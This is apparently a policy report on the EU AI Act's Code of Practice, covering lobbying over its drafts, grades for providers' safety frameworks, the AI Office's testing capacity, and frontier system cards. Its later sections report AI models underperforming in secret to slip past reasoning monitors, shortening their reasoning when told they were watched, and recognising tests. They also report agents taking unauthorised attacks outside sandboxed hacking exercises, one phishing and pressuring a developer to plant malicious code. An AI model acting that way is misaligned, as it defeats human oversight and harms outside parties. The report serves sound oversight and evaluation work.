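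Civil society and industry sometimes wanted the same change. In the first draft, the chairs encouraged providers to make their contracts conditional on customers promising to prevent outputs that closely resembled protected works. COMMUNIA (2024) objected that this could restrict lawful uses and had no legal basis. The second draft dropped the condition, which presumably pleased providers too. Reading only the companies' submissions could therefore lead someone to attribute the change to corporate lobbying.

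### Assessment by outsiders

The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office, before release. The chairs hadn't decided when such testing was appropriate or who was qualified to do it, and asked participants about both.

In December the chairs limited the requirement for outside assessment to cases where the provider couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. They wrote in the second draft that providers "in particular" had complained that there were still few established evaluators, that testing could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it could become a system of pre-approval. Some participants wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft. The chairs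 presented their text as a compromise and added that providers were free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

Providers' objections almost certainly affected the text here, but the objections may also have been correct. In the first draft, the chairs had already asked how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". That question could have come from a workshop they had held with providers before then, but anyone looking for qualified testers would soon have noticed the shortage.

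The third draft contained further concessions. According to the chairs' notes, they

- added an exception for models "safely derived" from another model,
- gave providers until November 2025 to find an adequate assessor,
- let providers turn down an assessor who wouldn't agree to protect trade secrets, and
- made clear that the AI Office didn't have to be involved in testing before release.

But the third draft was stricter in one way. Previously, a provider that found no qualified assessor only had to explain why. Now it also had to treat the missing assessment as a source of additional risk when deciding whether its model was acceptable. Industry bodies still complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

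The final Code kept the testing requirement. It no longer treats safely derived models as a separate exception, though some of them would presumably qualify as "similarly safe". Providers got useful exceptions, but testing did not become voluntary. Those who wanted mandatory testing got a rule that should apply to the most capable new models if a qualified tester is available.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

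Providers' influence is easiest to document in the rules on reporting. The first draft required signatories to send the AI Office their reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", especially before a release. The second draft required the report by the time of release and only encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs explained in their note that they made this change because providers were concerned that submitting a report might suggest they needed approval.

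The final Code went further in the same direction by allowing 15 extra business days for the full report. For the invented model going on sale on 1 March 2027, the AI Office would have received the report in February under the first draft, if the company had made its decision by then. The second draft encouraged delivery by 15 February. Under the final Code, the full report arrives on 22 March.

The change seems larger than the providers' legal concern required. They had a point, because the Act doesn't make release depend on official approval, but the chairs could have kept the earlier deadline and stated that the provider didn't need to wait for an answer. The change also affects how much the AI Office depends on providers, because the Office has the least time to check a provider's account when the account arrives after the model's release.

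The rules on publication changed in a similar way. Under the first draft, signatories would publish their safety frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and commercial secrets. After providers complained that publishing reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act, the second draft allowed system cards instead of the reports. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries. The providers' legal objection was stronger here than for the timing of reports, because none of the four duties in Article 55 is a duty to publish. CAIDP, an American non-profit that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft's requirements moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

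One less prominent change may matter as much to the AI Office. The first draft required any report that a signatory shared with the Office to be the same one it used internally to decide on a release. This would have ruled out the double record-keeping that Ayres and Braithwaite described in drug companies. The second draft drops this requirement. The lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes don't mention it, and the chairs may have thought it impractical, since companies often base decisions on many documents.

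The other change was to the rules on a company's own review of whether its safety framework is adequate. The second and third drafts required the company to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the review within five business days. The final Code kept the review but dropped the duty to send it. The chairs made this change after March, and no public note explains it.

Some requirements became stricter. The third draft introduced fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the chairs extended how long companies had to keep incident records from 12 to 36 months because several stakeholders thought 12 was too short. The chairs reported broad agreement that incident reporting was important, which may be why they didn't cut it the way they cut the publication requirements.

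### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as did smaller companies including Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and said other parts of the rules were harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. At the beginning of the year, Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes.

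Many of the significant changes between drafts went in the direction Meta wanted, but Meta still didn't sign the Code. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that the final Code was strict.

The other companies' signatures are equally poor evidence that the Code was weak. A company will sign if it expects signing to be cheaper or safer than proving compliance on its own, so a fairly demanding Code could attract the same companies as a very weak one. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and that departures from EU copyright law or the exposure of trade secrets could harm competitiveness. xAI's partial signature is more informative because it shows that at least one developer of very large models found the Safety and Security chapter easier to accept than the Copyright chapter. This fits insiders' accounts of where companies had resisted most.

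Rightsholders, like CCIA Europe, were dissatisfied with the final text. A coalition of organisations representing authors, publishers, musicians and others called the Code and its accompanying documents a missed opportunity to protect their work. A protection for rightsholders in the December draft had been removed by July.

### Other causes for the same changes

Possible causes of the changes that suited industry include lobbying, the Code's legal limits, the chairs' own judgement and the wish to get companies to sign. More than one of these could have influenced the same provision.

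If legal limits had been decisive, the chairs would have cut whatever went beyond the Act, regardless of who wanted it, and kept it out of later versions. The changes on publication fit this fairly well. The changes on discrimination fit less well, because discrimination partly came back in the final text even though the Act's definition of systemic risk hadn't changed. The chairs may have found a better reading of the definition, but protests from lawmakers and civil society are at least as likely an explanation.

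The chairs' own judgement explains at least one important change. In the second draft, signatories had to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a scale that would allow comparison between companies. The chairs removed this requirement in March because, as they wrote in the third draft, it contradicted the freedom they had given signatories to define tiers in different ways. The contradiction was real, and their reason doesn't depend on anyone's request, although they could also have resolved it by giving companies less freedom. Companies may well have been pleased with the change, but the AI Office lost a way to notice when one company's limit was much laxer than another's.

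If the chairs mainly wanted companies to sign, the late changes should have favoured those that might otherwise refuse. The removal of the measure on third-party datasets and the extra time for Model Reports fit this explanation. The stronger safeguards against infringing outputs do not fit it, because companies resisted most on copyright. The chairs may have conceded some points so that they could hold firm on others, which would be normal in a negotiation but is very hard to detect from the finished text.

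The evidence that providers' requests led to changes is strongest for the timing of reports and the rules on publication, where the chairs gave providers' complaints as the reason for a change. For discrimination and third-party datasets, there is a documented request and a matching change, but no record that one led to the other. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture also depends on whether a change made the Code worse at achieving the Act's aims. That is easier to argue for late reports than for an exception that applies when no qualified tester exists.

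Several records would help to separate the possible causes:

- The 336 submissions on the second draft, with names and dates, would show who else wanted discrimination off the compulsory list. If academics and governments had asked for the same thing, the companies' papers would matter less.
- Minutes of the provider workshops would show whether Google or Microsoft made the argument to the chairs directly, and how the chairs responded.
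- Legal advice from the AI Office would show whether its lawyers had told the chairs that a provision exceeded the Act, and whether they did so before or after companies complained.
- Correspondence about signing would show whether a company had made its signature conditional on a particular change.
- The working versions from April to July 2025, with the drafters' comments, would show when each late change appeared and who proposed it.

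The working versions would be the most useful, because the chairs did not publicly explain the changes they made in those months. For example, removing the measure on third-party datasets the day after a call with a provider would suggest a concession, but removing it weeks earlier, after a lawyer's note that the Act didn't support it, would suggest a correction.

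## How well the providers' own safety documents hold up

Companies make public part of what they write when assessing their own models. Most leading companies publish a safety framework, and many release a system card with each major model, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. Several groups have graded these documents, but none of the studies discussed here scores them against the final Code.

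### Grades for the safety frameworks

The most detailed scoring is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

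Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could improve their frameworks a lot by borrowing from others. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored firm promises higher than phrases like "may consider", which most companies used for drastic steps such as pausing development.

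The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and not all graded every area. They received the relevant parts of the Code as background but didn't have to use them as a marking scheme.

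The table shows the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter that appear in either study, plus Meta.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute (2026) | Signed the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | C- | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes, through Google |
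| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | D | Yes |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No published framework | F | Yes |

The seven signatories with a percentage score have a median of 18 percent, the same as the median for all twelve companies. This is weak evidence of the Code's effect, because some of the frameworks were older than the Code. For example, Stelling and colleagues used a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework.

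The two studies rank the companies similarly, but they aren't independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own experts decided the grades. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

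Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that a company meets a third of the Code's requirements. High scores can also mislead, because a company gets credit for defining a danger threshold clearly even if it sets the threshold far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

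The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use outside testers but offer them payment, which the experts saw as a limit on their independence. A company could therefore lose marks for paying its testers, even though the Code probably allows payment. An earlier grading sheet (Future of Life Institute, 2025) listed the Code's rule on outside evaluators alongside the practices of eight companies. This is about the closest link between the institute's grading and the Code.

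### What companies did before the Code

Poor frameworks would be less of a concern if the Code had only written down what every company was already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of existing practice by listing passages from more than a dozen companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. It doesn't judge whether any company complied or whether the measures were good. The report is dated 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code replaced that draft.

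A matching passage shows that at least one company had considered something similar, but its competitors may not have. The median framework scored 18 percent, while copying competitors' practices could raise a score to 51 percent, which suggests that practices differed widely. The Code could therefore contain little that was new to the industry as a whole and still require a lot of most companies.

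### Changes that companies don't point out

A company can also revise its framework after someone has graded it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks. For each change that affected what a company had promised, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's announcement or changelog would have learned about it.

By a strict count, the companies' own accounts of their revisions did not specifically disclose 64 percent of the changes. This count includes changes mentioned only in general terms, such as when a company announced less prescriptive safeguards without saying which ones. Without those, the figure is 30 percent. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

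Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating" research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the doubling and the dates, leaving only "historical rates" as the comparison, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of the 86 significant changes were unannounced on the strict count.

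Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. But companies also added 173 new commitments, and if each of these counts as a strengthening, just under half of all changes went in the weaker direction. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

Zhu had Anthropic's model Claude code the documents first and then decided the disputed cases. No other person coded them independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Using an Anthropic product to assess Anthropic is also awkward, although the company's two scored revisions were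 near the middle, at 56 and 67 percent.

As Zhu points out, a general description can satisfy the Code's changelog requirement. The AI Office is better placed than the public to see what has changed, because it receives every new version and can compare the texts, but it has difficulty finding the staff time to do so.

### Refusals that count as correct answers

Providers make promises in their safety frameworks and report results in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable model at the time, shows how much judgement those results can involve.

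OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for biological risk, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to see whether Astra had reached that level. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, a missing answer could mean either that Astra couldn't answer or that it refused to. OpenAI therefore reported two scores, one as measured and one that counted refusals as correct.

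| Test | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The choice affects the result only for the practical know-how test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. OpenAI gave Astra credit for 16 questions that it had refused or only partly answered for safety reasons.

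OpenAI measured the 38 correct answers and, more or less, the 16 refusals, which it detected automatically. How Astra would have answered those 16 questions without its safety training is a judgement. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 of them right and scored 70 percent, below the threshold. If it had done as well on them as on the 44 questions it answered, it would have scored 86 percent, above the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities, in effect makes the second assumption by leaving refusals out of its own scores.

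OpenAI made the most cautious choice, since counting every refusal as correct can only make the model look more dangerous. It also published both scores, so readers who disagree can use the other one. The choice probably didn't affect the final classification. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and it would have done so on two even if refusals hadn't been counted as correct. OpenAI gives no fixed number that a model has to pass, and describes the classification as a precaution.

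OpenAI could replace much of this judgement with a measurement. For tests of its next level, "Critical", it also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. Running the 60 questions on that version would measure the model's knowledge far more directly, and would fit the Code's rules on access for testers.

The thresholds are harder to replace. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to set them for three new tests at the Critical level, and that it had relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. More accurate testing might change Astra's score, but it can't show that 0.60 is the right threshold.

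### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Before it answers, a model such as Astra writes out its reasoning in a "chain of thought". Companies have other AI models read this text for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. In the system card, OpenAI reports that this monitoring was substantially less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

One test measured how well the models could control their reasoning when told, for instance, to avoid certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. In another test, OpenAI told both models to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded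 that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret.

Monitors did much better when they could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. In a test where Astra had instructions to attack a planted target, a monitor that saw both caught every successful attack. Most of the worrying results also came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to hide something. But in the planted-target test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and that monitor missed more of the attacks.

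OpenAI released the model anyway. It regards alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want and allow, as the main protection against harm, and monitoring as an extra layer. Astra had done better than Sol on alignment. When OpenAI had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitors flagged more serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

Those counts are measurements, but OpenAI's conclusion that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring is a judgement. No test can settle it, because behaviour and monitoring have no common unit. OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it didn't state the limit.

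The evidence for better behaviour also depends partly on the monitoring. Astra's reasoning showed signs of knowing that it was in a test in 9.6 percent of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI checked for this by excluding the tasks in which either model expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can only exclude tasks in which a model writes down its suspicion, and Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide.

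Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version. The model showed awareness of being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI included both groups' findings in its own system card, so the card reports unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

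### Martino Lena's case for a list of judgements

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) uses both Astra decisions to criticise the Code. She argues that the Code specifies the stages at which a company must explain itself, but lets the company decide which choices to explain and in how much detail. For example, a choice about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a dangerous ability can then look like an ordinary technical step. She accepts that OpenAI's decisions may be defensible, but objects that nothing requires the company to present them as decisions.

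Her third example is Anthropic, which didn't give the UK institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. She writes that either decision could have been made in good faith, but that regulators shouldn't have to depend on that.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the steps in a model's life that require a value judgement. Each provider would be free to make its own decisions but would state what it decided at each step and on what principles. For example, it might explain how it counted refusals. The Office could then compare the answers and notice if one provider was consistently more lenient than the rest.

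The argument for required entries is stronger for monitoring than for refusals. OpenAI explained how it treated refusals and published both scores, so a regulator already has enough information to object. For monitoring, OpenAI left out a limit that a required entry could have made it state.

Her list would also restore some of the comparability that the chairs gave up when they dropped the common scale for risk tiers. But companies could fill it in with standard phrases, and it wouldn't help the Office check whether a reported score is correct. The Office can ask a provider the questions on her list in a request for information, without waiting for a new Code, but a public list would ensure that every provider got the same ones.

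### When a company's own tests stop a release

OpenAI went ahead in the case described in the Astra system card, but later that month it decided to hold back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests.

OpenAI had accepted delays before. After a security incident that summer, it introduced stricter requirements and paused a large training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August.

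The shelved release is better evidence about self-assessment than any grade for a framework, because it shows what the company did when a test result was unwelcome and acting on it was presumably expensive. Shelving the model also fits the reasoning OpenAI had given for releasing GPT-6 Astra, since a model that does badly on alignment shouldn't go on sale if alignment is the main protection.

But it was one decision by one company, which had set the standard itself. Another provider could get similar results, apply a more lenient standard and release its model, and the Code might allow this if the provider justified it. We also can't tell from the decision whether OpenAI's tests missed any problems. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported finding gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring after the company gave it deep access.

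### What the graders couldn't read

A more basic limitation of the studies that grade companies is that they rely mainly on public documents, while the AI Office may receive fuller ones. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra system card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. The Future of Life Institute also surveys the companies, but it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

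*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards". The two overlap, but the Code prescribes what a Model Report contains, while a company has much more freedom over what goes into a system card.

A poor grade can therefore mean that a company did poor work or that it kept good work private. Mistral AI got an F because it hasn't published a framework. But it has signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework, which the graders would not have seen. The graders may also have read the wrong document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but Stelling and colleagues scored its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy because that was the more comprehensive of the two.

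More detail helps the AI Office only if it covers the doubtful points. If OpenAI drew the minimum of five random samples from the 60 practical know-how questions, there would be about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the 16 for which Astra got credit without a correct answer. The Office could then read Astra's refusal, but it still wouldn't know whether the model could have answered the question.

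## What the AI Office can test without the providers

The AI Office would have to run its own tests to find out whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it. It would need access to a suitable version of the model, people with the skill to test it, and a way to interpret the results without simply repeating the provider's own threshold. It may have to rely on providers for any of these. A larger budget would let the Office hire skilled testers, but it wouldn't help if a provider refused to share its newest model.

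### Staff and money

The AI safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3, oversees the most capable models. The best figure for its size when enforcement began is probably 38 people, which a Commission official gave Soares. The official said the whole Office had 145, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. Other reports differ slightly. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, put it at 37. In June, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Parliament that the unit had more than 40, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). People joining and leaving could account for these differences.

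The Commission has also proposed 38 posts in addition to the existing 38. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described a team that the EU had launched on 31 July. According to Soares, the additional posts were still a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that the Commission had begun advertising contract positions in the safety and compliance units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The Office therefore seems to have started enforcement without the additional staff.

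If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as its drafters assumed, the safety unit has 2.5 to 7.6 members per company, counting managers and assistants.

A rough calculation suggests that the Office could still test some models itself. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test a model. If two people spent that long on each of the four compulsory risks, one model would take 2 × 4 × 20 = 160 person-days. Nine members of the unit doing nothing else for 220 days a year would have 1,980 person-days, enough for about 12 models. They could test one model from each of the leading companies, but not every update. This calculation leaves out the time needed to build the tests and follow legal procedures, and it assumes that the nine include specialists in biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation.

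The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is the obvious comparison because it tests many of the same models. An early 2025 article in the European Business Review put the institute's staff at over 150. At the time, the AI Office had about 85 people, only about 30 of whom worked on the Act. The EU safety unit's staff of 38 is still only a quarter of the institute's 2025 figure. The institute also has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on testing and research.

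The institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to think tank figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Neither sum shows how much is spent on testing models. The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reports. The AI Office already has almost that many people in total, but about half work outside the safety and compliance units. Those two units would have about 110 staff combined if the Commission filled all the proposed posts. Pour Demain wants stronger enforcement, so its figure isn't a neutral estimate of the workload.

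In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. More testers would help verify test results but would be much less useful for verifying computing power, because most of the evidence for it is in the company's own records.

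Hiring good testers is also harder than funding their posts. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission would need to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent much of his career on telecoms policy, but has no direct experience in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the work on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left.

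People from the companies know things that are hard to learn elsewhere. They could also bring the industry's assumptions with them, and cultural capture might start that way, but two people's careers are not evidence that it has started.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late September the New York Times had concluded, from more than 20 interviews on AI policy, that the know-how for enforcement was still being built. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to a technology that changes so fast.

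### Sixty experts and a scientific adviser

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. Their specialities include testing what models can do, hacking risks and measuring the computing power used in training. During their terms, members can't be employed by a model provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Their declarations of interest are public.

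The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but most members have other jobs and the panel mainly advises, so it adds less testing capacity than 60 full-time testers would. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), some members can be paid for specific tasks. If a third of its members agree (20 people when every seat is filled), the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office can refuse.

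The European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, four of the thirteen people who drafted the Code. They know what its vaguer provisions were meant to achieve, which would help if a company interpreted one too narrowly. They are a less obvious choice for judging whether the Code demands enough.

The AI Office has also filled the vacant post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, whose work will cover testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). In November 2026 the Commission's list of panel members also included him. This overlap makes the panel a little less separate from the Office it advises, though it doesn't connect the panel to the companies.

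The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed self-improving AI and how well people can monitor models. OpenAI has published a finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but panel members would need access to the model's full reasoning to measure this themselves.

### Tests that the companies haven't seen

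The AI Office has hired outside organisations to build some of the tests it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids, due by 25 August, for contracts worth up to €9.08 million. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the sums for the different risks.

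| Subject of the contract | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | €1.2 million |
| Sixth contract, not tied to one of these risks | About €1.1 million (the remainder) |

The contractors for each risk hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could lead to harm, and use the results to set specific scenarios and thresholds for the tests. They also develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the tender notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*.

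Companies can't prepare their models for test questions that are kept private. Published tests often end up in training data, so a model can be prepared for them even if nobody intends it.

The thresholds could make the Office less dependent on providers to interpret test results. In the invented example of a model's release, the Office had no figure to compare with the company's dangerous tier. A threshold from the contractors would give it one if the tests were similar enough.

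An official threshold would still be a judgement, and the Commission's contractors may well have to rely partly on expert opinion, as OpenAI did. But they have an advantage over OpenAI because they aren't waiting to release a model.

Private tests also don't solve the problem Apollo Research had with Astra's awareness of being tested. A model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. Apollo had access and plenty of skill, but the result was still hard to interpret.

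A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first contract in the table. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) is developing the biological tests, and the other members include SaferAI and the research organisation GovAI. If six organisations shared the €1.8 million equally, each would get €300,000, which would pay for a few specialists but not a laboratory. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won the contract on sociotechnical risks with its partners.

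Some of these organisations also have other roles in the supervision of AI models. SecureBio's experience testing Astra should improve its tests for the Commission. But if the Commission wanted SecureBio's staff to evaluate an OpenAI model on its behalf, it would have to consider any recent contracts between SecureBio and OpenAI.

SaferAI grades companies' safety frameworks and campaigns for firm enforcement. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The advice is sensible, though the Office is paying SaferAI. Few groups can do this work, and Lawfare describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own staff.

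### Somewhere safe to run the tests

The German trade magazine etailment, citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the work. The Commission gave no details when asked, so it is unclear how far the work has got.

A secure environment is a set of computers on which a model can act without reaching anything outside them. For example, a tester might let a model attack a copy of a company's network to see how far it gets. The tester has to be sure that the model can't attack a real network instead.

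The UK institute ran into this difficulty between 25 and 28 July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing identities, sending phishing emails and pressuring a developer. The institute's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour.

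The institute had years of practice and far more staff than the AI Office's safety unit. A less experienced tester might have taken longer to notice. But the incident also shows the value of independent testing, because the institute learned from its own logs how Mythos 5 had behaved, without waiting for Anthropic to report it.

If the Commission tests a model through the provider's API, it controls the computers that the model acts on in the test, but the provider still controls the servers that run the model. To run the model on its own machines, the Commission would need the weights, which companies guard very closely.

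### How ENISA got access to Mythos

The AI Office could test most released models without a provider's cooperation by buying access as an ordinary customer, though the models' safeguards would hide some of their abilities. In August 2026 it also launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These could help the Office hear about flaws that providers' documents leave out, if people trust them enough to use them.

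Buying access wasn't possible for Anthropic's Mythos, which the company previewed in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected institutions, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. The UK institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test it.

The EU had to lobby for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that in late May Anthropic proposed letting ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the model. By then, several of the main political groups in the European Parliament were warning about dependence on foreign models such as Mythos (*European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, Agence Europe).

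Months of negotiation followed over the type and extent of ENISA's access. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they could use Mythos. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one foreign government body had the model while ENISA was waiting.

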